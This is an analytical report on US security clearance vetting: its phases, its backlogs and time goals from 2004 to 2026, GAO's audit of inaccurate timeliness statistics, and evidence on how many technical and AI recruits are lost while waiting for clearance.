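# Delays and Attrition from Security Vetting of Scarce Technical Researchers

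## What security vetting involves and where the waiting arises

Security vetting is the checking of a person's identity, history and associations before they are given sensitive access. Governments vet most heavily for work with classified information, which officials restrict because its release would damage national security. In the United States, people who pass receive a security clearance, a formal decision that they may see classified information up to a stated level. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reports that about 5.4 million people were eligible for access to classified information or for other sensitive posts in October 2022. About 5 million of them were Defense Department staff or contractors. More than 100 federal departments and agencies take part in the vetting process.

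A U.S. House of Representatives report from the 110th Congress (2007–2008) traced clearance backlogs to growth in the number of government and contractor jobs that need a clearance, especially after September 11, 2001. GAO put the Defense Department's clearance program on its list of high-risk government activities in 2005 and took it off in 2011. In January 2018, Federal News Network reported that GAO had added the government-wide process to the list. Scientists and engineers in high demand can accept another job during a wait of months. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because the government's quarterly figures cover processing times and pending cases but not candidates who gave up.

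### Clearance levels and the citizenship rule

US officials classify information as Secret if they expect its release to cause serious damage to national security, and as Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. For a Secret clearance, investigators rely mostly on records; for Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant. Under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that the executive branch began in 2018, officials sort cases by risk instead. The Moderate tier includes Secret clearances and the High tier includes Top Secret ones. Both tiers also cover "public trust" jobs that involve no classified material, so figures for High tier cases only approximate those for Top Secret cases.

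Sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which comes mostly from intelligence sources and methods, is held in separately controlled programs, and an official must approve a person's access to it on top of a Top Secret clearance. The US Code's *Security clearances* (2019) section also requires the person to have a "need to know". The same section bars an agency from adding its own investigative requirements without permission from the official who oversees clearances, but it exempts polygraph examinations. Applicants to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) therefore take a polygraph that Top Secret applicants elsewhere may not have to take. A former CIA and National Security Agency executive, writing in Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, called the CIA's process "uniquely intimidating, intrusive and exhausting" and said it had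 taken about six months.

Normally only US citizens can get a clearance. The Institute for Law & AI, in a report on bringing outside specialists into government during an AI emergency, notes that this excludes a significant portion of the AI experts who live in America. A narrow exception in Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, lets an agency give limited access to a non-citizen with special expertise when it has compelling reasons. The access covers a specific program or contract and cannot exceed the level that the US government would release to the person's own country. Investigators must also be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. For contractor employees, this permission is called a limited access authorization and can go no higher than Secret.

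### One engineer's case

An ordinary candidate, invented here as an example, might be a machine-learning engineer and US citizen with an offer from a Defense Department office for a post that needs a Top Secret clearance. She did her doctorate alongside colleagues from a dozen countries, worked for two start-ups, one of which has since closed, and used cannabis while living in California.

A researcher cannot apply for a clearance by herself. According to *Step-by-Step Security Clearance Process*, a guide from the recruitment site ClearanceJobs, the employer first makes a job offer that depends on the clearance, then sponsors her case. If she joins a young defense company, there may be an earlier wait while the company gets its own clearance. The National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains that a company needs this clearance before it can access classified information, and that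 a government office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. The company then has 20 days to submit its ownership records, a declaration of foreign interests and a list of key managers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) examines every parent company and private equity sponsor in the chain, so a start-up with complicated investors may take longer to clear.

**Initiation.** The engineer fills in a long questionnaire covering her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, finances and drug use. A security officer at the hiring office reviews it and sends it to the investigators. Officials at most of the agencies GAO examined said applicants take 3 to 10 days to complete the form, plus 2 to 5 days to correct any errors. DCSA officials said they find errors in 5 percent of applications, while officials at the US Agency for International Development said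 50 percent.

Investigators can also reject the whole package for problems such as missing fingerprints or a request for the wrong level of investigation. They rejected 2.9 percent of cases between April and June 2026, and each took an average of 12.5 days to fix, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs the reform. Rejections therefore add only about a third of a day to the average wait, but an engineer whose package is rejected loses nearly two weeks on average.

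**Investigation.** DCSA does about 95 percent of federal background investigations; the CIA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and some two dozen other agencies do all or some of their own. Investigators check the engineer's records and interview her and her former employers, neighbors, friends and family. Her start-up has closed, so they have to track down a former manager. They also have questions about her former laboratory colleagues abroad that a domestic database can't answer.

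Much of a recruit's wait has nothing to do with her, because her case is in a queue. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) describes investigation as the longest phase and the number of pending cases as the main factor in how long it takes. That number rose in the spring of 2026, partly because the military and other agencies sent in more requests and partly because continuous vetting, the automated record checks on people who already hold clearances, produced more alerts for investigators to follow up. A new recruit therefore competes for investigators' time with people the government cleared years ago. The supply of investigators has long been a constraint. Federal News Network quoted GAO in 2005 calling a shortage of trained investigators a major obstacle to finishing on time, and GAO was again pressing the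 government to expand investigator capacity in 2017.

**Adjudication.** An official called an adjudicator then reads the file and decides whether to grant eligibility, using national guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, finances and drug involvement. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports that the agency makes 85 percent of national security clearance decisions. Most agencies outside the Defense Department make these decisions for their own employees.

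The engineer's cannabis use is not necessarily disqualifying. The adjudicator considers how recent and frequent it was, and may send questions back if the file leaves that unclear, which adds another round of inquiry. According to ClearanceJobs, processing time depends mainly on the clearance level, the agency, and whether there is significant unfavorable information. The Institute for Law & AI says the drug standards may disqualify or discourage people from places such as Silicon Valley, where use is more common.

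If the clearance is granted, the office may still have to arrange SCI access, and a polygraph if it uses one, before the researcher can do the job she accepted. Some employers let her start earlier on partial checks while the investigation continues. If all the work is in a classified facility, she may have little to do after an early start.

### What the time goals measure

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, now in the US Code, sets deadlines for deciding clearance applications. Since December 2009, it has required each adjudicating agency, "to the extent practical", to decide at least 90 percent of applications within an average of 60 days, with no more than 40 for investigation and 20 for adjudication. For the three years before that, the goal was 80 percent within an average of 120 days, with no more than 90 for investigation and 30 for adjudication. The count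 begins when the investigating agency receives a completed application, so it excludes the time the applicant spends on the questionnaire.

A 2019 law, codified separately, set different targets by clearance level. By the end of 2021, agencies were to issue 90 percent of Secret decisions within 30 days and 90 percent of Top Secret decisions within 90 days. This kind of test is stricter than an average because quick cases cannot make up for slow ones. Congress let the Performance Accountability Council substitute other metrics if it certified that they should achieve much the same results. In practice, officials worked to their own goals. As of early 2025, the goal for the fastest 90 percent of initial Top Secret cases was 114 days, according to GAO's account in Homeland Security Newswire.

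The current end-to-end goals are 40 days for Moderate risk and 75 days for High risk. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY2023 Q4 Personnel Vetting* (2023) described the new timeliness targets as "substantially more aggressive and aspirational" when the guidance behind them came out.

| Goal | Secret / Moderate risk | Top Secret / High risk | Cases that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Act, December 2006 to December 2009 | 120 days on average | 120 days on average | 80% of applications |
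| 2004 Act, from December 2009 | 60 days on average | 60 days on average | 90% of applications |
| 2019 law, by the end of 2021 | 30 days or fewer | 90 days or fewer | 90% of decisions |
| Present end-to-end goals | 40 days on average | 75 days on average | All cases |

The last column matters a good deal for technical recruits. Since the 2004 Act, officials have usually excluded the slowest tenth of cases from the averages they report. A candidate with foreign colleagues, a defunct employer and some drug use to explain seems likelier than most to fall in that tenth, and so to be left out of the published average. The Performance Accountability Council did not report on all background investigation cases until its figures for April to June 2026.

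The Council defines end-to-end time as the period from when an agency starts collecting information from the applicant to the date a decision appears in a government repository. But GAO found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances, had started the count on the day the applicant submitted the form, leaving out up to 15 days spent filling in and correcting it. Officials planned to include that time from fiscal year 2026.

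### Four ways to lose a candidate

If an engineer's desk is still empty a year after she was offered the job, the government may have lost her in any of four quite different ways. Arguments about slow vetting tend to attribute every such vacancy to delay.

A candidate may withdraw during the wait because another company has made an offer or because she can no longer put off moving house. Delay can cause such withdrawals, but some candidates would have taken the better-paid job in the first week anyway, and others drop out because they expect a refusal. The losses caused by delay are the people who would have started work if the answer had come quickly.

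The adjudicator may refuse a candidate clearance. A faster process would deliver the same refusal sooner, which is kinder to everyone but leaves the post vacant. To change the number of refusals, officials would have to change the standards or the thoroughness of the checks, and that decision is more about risk than speed.

Faster processing would not get a Top Secret clearance for a researcher who is a citizen of India or France rather than the United States, because the citizenship rule excludes her. The large share of foreign nationals among AI researchers is therefore good evidence of the harm done by that rule, but poor evidence of the harm done by slow vetting.

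A researcher may also never apply. Delay is one cause among several, and it is hard to separate from the others, which are lower pay, the polygraph, worry about past drug use, and dislike of the questions. The Performance Accountability Council says that many otherwise qualified candidates have forgone government work because of vetting, but it gives no number. It blames the whole experience, including onerous paperwork and repeated fingerprinting as well as the months of waiting. DCSA plans to begin surveying people undergoing vetting in December 2027, but the survey will miss everyone who never entered the process.

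Withdrawals are also hard to separate from refusals, because cases with potential problems tend to take longest. People still waiting in the eighth month therefore probably include a larger share than usual of those an adjudicator would have refused, and attributing all their withdrawals to delay overstates the loss. Withdrawal counts can also understate the loss. Employers who expect long waits may consider only people who already hold clearances, in which case engineers without them never get an offer to withdraw from.

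A candidate's withdrawal does more harm when few others can do the work. An office that loses an accountant can usually turn to the next candidate, but few people are qualified for AI security work, and most of them have jobs elsewhere. The Institute for Law & AI describes the government's own expert teams as typically small and overextended, while companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security. It also finds that even the government's expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A company that needs no clearance can have an engineer at work within weeks.

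Hypothetically, if one in twenty waiting candidates takes another job each month, about 26 percent will have left after six months. If one in ten does, about 47 percent will have left. Candidates with the most offers probably leave soonest, so a headcount understates what the employer has lost. A replacement also has to start clearance from the beginning. If an engineer withdraws in month five of a six-month process, the position stays empty for at least eleven months, even if the office has a second candidate ready to begin vetting.

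## Official figures on the backlog and waiting times

Estimating vetting attrition (the loss of wanted candidates to the checks or the delay) requires a reliable figure for the wait, because candidates who wait longer have more chances to take another job. The US government publishes the number of pending background investigations and the average number of days that cases take. Both figures have varied widely since 2014. They are hard to use because officials have changed what they count and auditors found errors in most of the reported times they checked.

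### Pending investigations, 2014 to 2026

About 190,000 investigations were pending in August 2014. The total had grown to over 709,000 by September 2017, according to GAO. It peaked at about 725,000 in 2018 and fell to about 565,000 by February 2019. The later figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's quarterly charts.

| Date | Pending investigations | What the count includes |
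|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | about 190,000 | All case types |
| September 2017 | over 709,000 | All case types |
| 2018 peak | about 725,000 | All case types |
| February 2019 | about 565,000 | All case types |
| September 2024 | 259,000 | Initial cases |
| September 2025 | 162,000 | Initial cases |
| December 2025 | 109,000 | Initial cases |
| January 2026 | 98,000 | Initial cases |
| March 2026 | 101,000 | Initial cases |
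| June 2026 | 121,000 or over 152,000 | Two official totals |

The backlog's growth to 2018 followed the loss of the government's largest investigation contractor, U.S. Investigations Services. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most federal background investigations, decided in 2014 not to extend the company's contract after allegations about how it carried out its quality reviews. The company and its parent agreed to a $30 million settlement in 2015, without any finding of liability.

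OPM could not replace that capacity quickly. Hiring slows the work at first because experienced investigators have to leave their own cases to train new ones. The National Background Investigations Bureau (NBIB), which took over the work inside OPM in October 2016, had approval for 1,975 federal investigators by fiscal year 2017, up from 1,375 two years earlier. By July 2017 it had filled 1,620 of those posts, and 1,513 of the investigators were fully trained. Because of turnover, NBIB assumed it would have 277 vacancies at any given time. Contractors did about 60 percent of the fieldwork, and four new fieldwork contracts took effect in December 2016. Even so, pending cases grew by an average of about 3,600 a week between October 2016 and July 2017.

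Other changes probably added to the backlog. From February 2014, federal employees reviewed every contractor report, whereas reviewers had previously checked only some. In 2015 hackers compromised OPM's background investigation records on 21.5 million people, and the government then had to plan a new computer system while still running the old ones. GAO does not divide the growth among these causes. The contractor's departure is the most likely main cause, since the backlog was still close to normal just before it.

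In July 2017 OPM officials told GAO they had enough investigators to stop the backlog from growing but not to reduce it. NBIB had assessed four staffing scenarios, and the two it considered most feasible would have returned the inventory to a normal level in fiscal year 2022, which began in October 2021, at the earliest. When GAO put the government-wide clearance process on its high-risk list in January 2018, it cited delays, the lack of any measure of investigation quality, and problems with computer systems.

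The backlog's most recent fall began in late 2024, as DCSA changed how it worked through its cases. Officials' percentages for the fall are difficult to compare. The Performance Accountability Council reported a drop of 56 percent since January 2025, to about 117,000 cases. ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026) gives a drop of 65 percent, to about 100,000 in January 2026. Those percentages imply starting points of roughly 266,000 and 286,000, both above the highest quarter-end total on the Council's recent charts. Officials may have measured from a high point in the middle of a quarter or counted more kinds of cases. The quarter-end totals in the table are safer to use.

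In the spring of 2026 the Performance Accountability Council reported that DCSA was aiming for a backlog of about 80,000 cases by the end of September. Instead, the backlog had risen from its low point by the end of June. The Council published two different totals for that date, 121,000 in its main report and over 152,000 in its supplement.

The gap is most likely due to follow-up work on continuous vetting alerts, which rose from 9,000 to 27,000 cases during the quarter. Adding those 27,000 cases to the 121,000 gives 148,000, which nearly closes the gap. But the Council does not give this as the reason, and according to a footnote in the supplement, its inventory covers initial cases only, which should exclude follow-up work. If the 121,000 already includes follow-up cases, their increase explains almost all of that quarter's rise of 20,000. Until the Council explains the difference, the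 June 2026 inventory is best treated as a range.

### From pending cases to waiting time

In 2017 NBIB considered about 180,000 pending investigations, or roughly six weeks of work, a "healthy" inventory. Only the cases above that level are a backlog in the strict sense, although GAO and others often use the word for the whole inventory. By NBIB's standard, the backlog grew more than fiftyfold, from about 10,000 cases in August 2014 to about 545,000 at the 2018 peak, while the total inventory nearly quadrupled.

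A healthy number of pending cases depends on the workload and the time goals. In early 2026 the Council considered about 100,000 cases close to its target, and DCSA was aiming for fewer.

The number of pending cases gives a rough estimate of the wait through a simple relation that queueing theorists call Little's law:

pending cases = cases completed per day × average wait in days

If a healthy inventory of 180,000 cases represents six weeks of work, investigators complete about 30,000 cases a week. At that pace, the average wait with 725,000 cases pending is about 24 weeks, or 170 days, four times as long as at the healthy level.

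That estimate assumes investigators completed cases at the peak as quickly as NBIB's healthy level implied. If they completed fewer, the average wait was longer. The estimate is also an average across all types of cases, and a Top Secret investigation with dozens of interviews takes far longer than a records check.

The figure of 725,000 also overstates how many recruits were waiting. In July 2017 only about 46 percent of the pending cases, some 327,000, were for initial clearances. Another 28 percent were reinvestigations of people who already had clearances, and the rest were mostly checks on whether people were suitable for federal jobs. A late reinvestigation is a security risk, but it does not usually leave a position vacant.

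Comparing the 2018 peak with recent totals is misleading because of this mix of cases. The Council has counted only initial cases since January 2022. It notes that the other types have averaged 10 percent of cases since then, but reinvestigations alone were 28 percent in 2017, so a 10 percent correction to the older figures would be much too small. A comparable total for 2017 is between 327,000, counting only initial clearances, and about 510,000, counting all suitability cases as well. On the narrowest count, the queue of 259,000 in September 2024 was only about a fifth shorter than in 2017, compared with a fall of more than 60 percent in the raw totals.

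Little's law can be checked against recent data. The Performance Accountability Council lists 399,000 initial Moderate risk cases and 142,000 initial High risk cases for the year to March 2026, or about 1,480 a day. Dividing the 100,696 cases pending at the end of that March by this daily rate gives an average wait of 68 days. The reported average for all investigations that quarter, weighting the two tiers by volume, was 73 days. The match is partly luck, because DCSA also handles other kinds of case, but it suggests that Little's law works well enough for rough estimates.

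For June 2026, the same formula gives 82 days if 121,000 cases were pending and 103 days if 152,000 were. The reported average for investigations that finished between April and June was about 64 days. These numbers are compatible because the average covers finished investigations, while the formula covers people still in the queue. Reported times are likely to rise in late 2026 unless DCSA completes more cases per day, and the Council has given a similar warning.

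The inventory also leaves out people who have been investigated but are waiting for an adjudicator's decision. From July to September 2025, adjudication averaged 40 days for High risk cases and 37 days for Moderate risk ones. Given the number of cases decided that quarter, roughly 57,000 people were probably waiting for a decision on a typical day, in addition to the 162,000 cases in DCSA's inventory.

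### How long the process takes

Official data on waiting times are sparse for the years when the backlog was growing fastest. The 2004 Act required the executive branch to report clearance times to Congress every year, but only through 2011. GAO found that reporting after that covered only part of the intelligence community.

GAO's public reports from the time show how many agencies missed their goals but not how many days clearances took. In fiscal year 2012, 73 percent of the agencies that GAO reviewed missed the time objectives for initial clearances, and in fiscal year 2016, 98 percent did. For Top Secret cases alone, 59 percent of agencies met the objectives in 2012 and 10 percent did in 2016. GAO gave each agency equal weight, so a small office affected the result as much as a large department. It left out the State Department because the department's inspector general had found errors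 in its data. The figures show that delays were widespread by the time the inventory peaked.

GAO has compiled the average end-to-end time for the fastest 90 percent of initial Top Secret clearances in each quarter from October 2021 to March 2025. Agencies missed the 114-day goal in all 14 quarters. They came closest in the second half of 2022, with an average of 127 days. By early 2025 the average was 206 days, and the Council's charts show it rising to 220 days for July to September 2025.

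That high point came a year after the inventory began to shrink from 259,000. The average covers only the cases that officials decide in a given quarter, so it rises when DCSA works through its oldest cases, even though the queue is getting shorter. A candidate who applied in the summer of 2025 could reasonably have expected a shorter wait than the 220 days reported at the time.

The Council also split that quarter's average into phases:

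| July to September 2025, fastest 90% | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, average days | 12 | 168 | 40 | 220 |
| High risk, goal | 5 | 45 | 15 | 75 |
| Moderate risk, average days | 4 | 68 | 37 | 109 |
| Moderate risk, goal | 5 | 15 | 10 | 40 |

Investigation took about three-quarters of the total time for High risk cases, so it has received most of the attention. But initiation and adjudication together took 52 days, against a goal of 75 days for the entire process. Even if investigators had met their 45-day goal exactly, the average High risk case would have taken 97 days.

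Since then the times have fallen sharply. The latest published averages use several different clocks, and they are easy to confuse:

| What officials timed | Period | Cases included | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, end to end | January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 148 |
| Moderate risk, end to end | January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 85 |
| High risk, investigation only | April to June 2026 | Fastest 90% | 67 |
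| High risk, investigation only | April to June 2026 | All | 82 |
| Moderate risk, investigation only | April to June 2026 | Fastest 90% | 49 |
| Moderate risk, investigation only | April to June 2026 | All | 57 |

The end-to-end figures run a quarter behind because officials collect them by hand. The Council projected little change for April to June. For a recruit to a Top Secret post, the most relevant number in the table is the 148-day average for the whole process, since the 67-day figure covers only part of it. Many recruits can start work sooner on a preliminary determination.

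The Council now publishes average investigation times for both the fastest 90 percent of cases and all cases, so the average for the slowest tenth can be calculated. The fastest 90 percent of High risk investigations averaged 67 days and all of them averaged 82, so the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days, more than three times as long as the others. The same calculation gives about 129 days for the slowest tenth of Moderate risk investigations. Rounding makes both estimates uncertain by ten days or so. The machine-learning engineer in the earlier example, with her foreign colleagues and defunct employer, should probably plan for an investigation lasting closer to seven months than two, plus time for adjudication.

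A figure of about 243 days also circulates for the Top Secret cases of contractors' employees, counting every case. The 148-day average leaves out the slowest tenth, but that does not explain the difference, because those cases would have to average about three years. The two figures must cover different groups of people or different periods.

The Council's figures for investigation times differ between documents. In its report for January to March 2026, it said High risk investigations were taking 57 days "by the end of the quarter" and called DCSA's investigation speed the fastest in more than a decade. Its next report gave 90 days for the same quarter. Both figures cover the fastest 90 percent of investigations, but the 57 days may describe only the last weeks of the quarter. For April to June, the main report gives 67 days for High risk investigations and the supplement gives 60.

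Even if the record for investigations stands, the whole process has been faster before. In late 2022, the average Top Secret case took 127 days from start to finish, three weeks less than the average High risk case in early 2026.

### What GAO found when it checked the figures

In December 2025 GAO published an audit of the data behind these statistics. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) collects figures from every agency that vets people for national security work. GAO took 305 of those statistics, from seven agencies, for April to June 2024 and recalculated them where possible from the agencies' records of individual cases.

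Of the 305 statistics, 191 (63 percent) were inaccurate or incomplete. Agencies had failed to supply 73 of these, and the other 118 did not match the underlying records. Half of those 118 were off by at least 50 percent. The Treasury Department, for instance, had reported starting 51 Top Secret investigations of government employees, but its case records showed six. The General Services Administration had reported two government employees waiting for a clearance decision, but its records showed 34.

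The timeliness figures were less accurate than average, with 36 of 42 wrong. One mistake by DCSA caused 30 of the errors. ODNI's instructions were to exclude the 10 percent of cases with the longest end-to-end times from every average. DCSA did this for the end-to-end average, but for each phase's average it instead excluded the 10 percent of cases that were slowest in that phase.

Ten invented cases show why this matters:

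| Case | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 100 | 20 | 180 |
| B | 10 | 300 | 20 | 330 |
| C | 10 | 100 | 120 | 230 |
| Each of the other seven | 10 | 100 | 20 | 130 |

ODNI's rule excludes only case B, which took longest overall. The other nine average about 16 days for initiation, 100 for investigation and 31 for adjudication, or 147 days end to end. DCSA's method excludes A from the initiation average, B from the investigation average and C from the adjudication average, which gives 10, 100 and 20 days, or 130 in total. DCSA's total is lower because its method removes the worst delay from every phase, when only one slow case should have been set aside, and this makes each phase look close to trouble-free.

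Almost half of the 30 affected figures were off by 20 percent or more. ODNI put GSA's average initiation time at 28 days instead of 36 and GSA's average adjudication time at 8 days instead of 14. It also credited the Defense Department with meeting a goal for contractor employees that the department had missed.

DCSA told GAO that it had used this method since fiscal year 2020 and had corrected it for data from October 2024 onward. GAO calculated that the mistake affected the measured times for 95 percent of completed clearances. The published times for individual phases were therefore too low from 2020 to 2024. The correction could partly explain a jump in the reported length of investigations around the end of 2024.

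The end-to-end averages are less prone to this mistake because DCSA removed the right cases when it calculated them. The Council's phase figures for July to September 2025 add up exactly to the end-to-end times, as they should when every average covers the same cases. The mistake cannot occur in averages over all cases.

The end-to-end averages excluded the time applicants spent on the questionnaire, which was up to 15 days. If applicants took the full 15 days, the average wait in early 2025 was about 220 days rather than 206.

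GAO audited only a single quarter and did not choose the seven agencies at random, although together they report on more than 90 percent of people with clearances. It could test whether a statistic matched an agency's case records, but not whether those records were right, so it may have missed some errors.

Clearance times at the intelligence agencies are the hardest to check. The CIA, the National Security Agency and three others send ODNI only totals, so ODNI cannot recalculate their averages from individual cases. In November 2023 the intelligence community's inspector general reviewed seven intelligence organizations and found that several did not record or report their clearance times accurately, and that the seven did not all use the same method to calculate them. Estimates of how long a cryptographer or machine-learning researcher waits to join one of these agencies are therefore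 based on weaker data than estimates for the Defense Department.

The Council accepted GAO's findings and said that ODNI would act on the recommendations. But ODNI neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, and told GAO that it lacked the infrastructure and expertise to audit other agencies' data.

### Technical recruits and withdrawals

None of these published series separates scientists and engineers from people in other jobs. The High risk average combines AI researchers with intelligence analysts, military officers and people in public trust jobs. Technical recruits might wait longer than average, as the engineer in the example probably would, or less if agencies process urgently needed specialists first. DCSA could check, since the questionnaire asks every applicant about past jobs.

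Withdrawals are also missing from the official figures. The eight kinds of data GAO examined include investigations started, cases awaiting a decision, and decided cases, which agencies report as approvals, denials or revocations. A candidate who withdraws fits none of these categories.

The published average end-to-end times include only candidates who stayed until a decision, so someone who withdraws in month five is not counted. If the candidates with the longest waits are the most likely to withdraw, the averages are lower than they would have been had everyone stayed.

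Errors in agencies' counts make it hard to estimate withdrawals by subtraction. In principle, an analyst could take the number of cases started in a year and subtract the number decided and any increase in the number pending. The remainder should be cases that ended without a decision, mostly withdrawals or canceled job offers. Because it is a small difference between large numbers, the estimate requires accurate counts. GAO found that 37 of the 48 statistics it checked on newly started investigations were inaccurate or incomplete, as were 32 of 56 on pending decisions and 47 of 112 on completed ones. When a department reports 51 new cases but its records show six, the estimate would mostly reflect clerical error.

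In 2017, GAO repeated a warning from its 2005 work that prospective employees might take jobs elsewhere instead of waiting for a clearance. It also warned that contractors might staff projects with people who already had clearances even when better-qualified people were available. It did not estimate how often either happens. The direct evidence comes from officials and employers who tried to hire technical staff and lost them.

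## Testimony and case reports of technical recruits lost to slow vetting

Officials who hire engineers and cybersecurity specialists for the US government have often said that they lose recruits to slow vetting. They are usually describing a pattern they have noticed at work. They rarely report how many people accepted an offer, how many of those withdrew, and how long they had waited, all of which are needed to judge how large the loss is.

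### Defense technology and AI

Brigadier General Dennis Crall of the Marine Corps, then the Defense Department's deputy principal cyber adviser, testified on February 26, 2019, at the House Armed Services Committee hearing *Department of Defense Information Technology, Cybersecurity, and Information Assurance* (2019). Defense One's *Security Clearance Delays Are Hurting the Pentagon's Tech Workforce* reports that he called the process of bringing people on board "very frustrating". He said that IT specialists stuck in the clearance process might "lose some interest", and that the department might then not get the result it wanted.

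In the remarks Defense One reported, Crall described a risk but did not say how many specialists had withdrawn. The article's headline presents the harm as fact. Defense One also inserted the word "possible" in brackets into his quotation, so he may have put the point more or less strongly than the article suggests. He had good reason to worry, though, because about 565,000 investigations were pending that month and Defense One reported that some clearances took nearly a year.

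Crall's figures were about the department's own hiring office. Five people were responsible for hiring the thousands of IT specialists the department needed, and he said the team had to double. They ran the Cyber Excepted Service, a special authority that makes it easier to hire IT specialists, and Crall blamed its slow use on a lack of staff. He had recently asked Deasy's office for more people. A specialist who gave up in 2019 could therefore have spent much of her wait in the hiring office's queue, with no easy way to tell which office was delaying her start date.

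Deasy's testimony also suggests clearances were only part of the problem. He said that U.S. Cyber Command and the Defense Information Systems Agency were "well on their way" to having the people they needed. The military services had been less successful. All of these organizations use the same clearance system, and Cyber Command probably needs high-level clearances at least as often as the services do. If clearance delays were the main obstacle, Cyber Command should have struggled too. Deasy said that the services' personnel offices needed to train people faster.

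The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defense, published its final report in March 2021. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the commission found that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had an alarming shortage of AI talent, partly because they struggled to compete with private salaries and partly because clearances were slow. Because the finding combines the two causes, it doesn't show how much the shortage would shrink if a clearance took a month.

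Eric Schmidt, chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and a former chief executive of Google, testified with three other commissioners at a joint House hearing on March 12, 2021. In the hearing transcript, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (House Armed Services Committee, 2021), Representative Elise Stefanik says the commission considered the talent deficit the greatest obstacle to being ready for AI by 2025.

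An agency can have a large talent deficit, meaning far fewer specialists than it needs, without losing anyone to vetting, for example if few people apply or Congress has not funded the posts. In their opening statements, Stefanik and the two subcommittee chairmen, James Langevin and Stephen Lynch, talked about training and retaining technical workers. Stefanik and Lynch both brought up the commission's proposal for a Digital Service Academy, a university that would train public servants in AI and other digital fields. None of the three mentioned clearances, though the academy's graduates would have needed them for classified work. Opening statements are short, so the omission is weak evidence of what the lawmakers thought.

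Some well-known departures from government AI offices involved staff who had already started work, so faster vetting would not have kept them. The Institute for Law & AI cites press reports from 2025 that several senior leaders and technical staff had left the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, formerly the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Department of Homeland Security hired roughly 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and a number of them have since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer of deferred resignation.

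### The 250 recruits waiting at CISA

On September 9, 2026, Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told reporters that about 250 incoming staff were waiting for security clearances. CISA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly to prevent the 'worst that could happen'*, reported that CISA had already screened and hired them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, called them "prospective hires", which is probably more accurate because Andersen had described the job offers as tentative in June.

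The 250 people in Andersen's figure were all still candidates when he spoke, not recruits already lost, and most of them may not have been waiting unusually long. MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees* reported in June that CISA planned to add 329 people and expected to have about 180 tentative offers out by the end of that month. Someone who received an offer on June 30 had waited 71 days by September 9. At the average speeds of early 2026, that person could expect a decision in late September for a Secret clearance and in late November for a Top Secret one.

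Nobody has reported how quickly waiting recruits take other jobs, which will determine how many of the 250 CISA loses. If all of them wait 148 days, the early 2026 average for High risk cases, CISA would lose about 12 people at a hypothetical withdrawal rate of 1 percent a month and about 55 at 5 percent. Andersen's remarks are consistent with either rate.

The White House later said that CISA had added more than 200 people in mission-critical roles and expected more than 400 others in the coming months, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Subtracting the 200 from the 250 doesn't show how many people withdrew, because some of the 200 may have started before September or needed no clearance, and some of the 250 may still have been waiting.

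CISA's vacancies mostly come from people leaving. It had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 early in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*. DHS had cut staff and encouraged others to leave, and a long government shutdown then left employees without full pay. During the shutdown, Andersen told Congress that six highly technical experts, from groups such as the threat hunting team, had resigned in one day. Six is a small number, but it is an actual count of technical specialists the government lost for reasons unrelated to vetting.

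The way CISA lost its staff may also make them harder to replace. Representative James Walkinshaw warned that recruiting would be difficult after officials had publicly criticized the agency and pushed people out, IBTimes UK reported. A recruit who withdraws in her third month may have tired of waiting, or may have read about the layoffs and decided the job was not secure. Only some of the 250 are likely to be technical specialists, because CISA was also hiring for emergency communications and its regional offices.

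### Interest from technologists outside government

Jennifer Anastasoff, executive director of the Tech Talent Project, told a public administration conference on November 9, 2026, that long hiring and security processes can lead candidates to take other jobs before the government is ready for them. She also disputed the idea that pay alone keeps experienced technologists away, MeriTalk reported. Her organization tries to bring technologists into federal and state government, and roughly 11,000 had expressed interest in serving through it.

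The 11,000 are evidence that many technologists would consider the work. But expressing interest takes little effort, and the figure covers people at every stage before a job offer, so it cannot be used to estimate how many had an offer and withdrew.

Anastasoff suggested that managers ask themselves whether they could hire an interested candidate within two months. A Secret clearance alone took an average of 85 days in early 2026. At that pace, an agency would miss the two-month mark even if it made the offer on the first day, unless it let the recruit start work after only partial checks.

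At the same event, Arun Gupta, chief executive of the NobleReach Foundation, a nonprofit that connects technology talent with public service, said that his program's first group drew 250 applicants for 20 places, and that later groups drew 1,300 and then 3,000. These figures are evidence against the idea that the government's reputation for slow, intrusive procedures scares off most young technologists before they apply. They are weaker evidence about people in mid-career, who have more to lose by waiting, or about jobs that need a high-level clearance.

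The government has also managed to hire experienced engineers. The Office of Personnel Management's US Tech Force has recruited nearly 500 engineers from the private sector to secure government systems, according to the White House announcement covered by IBTimes UK. Assessing attrition during vetting would also require knowing how many engineers accepted places and how many dropped out before starting.

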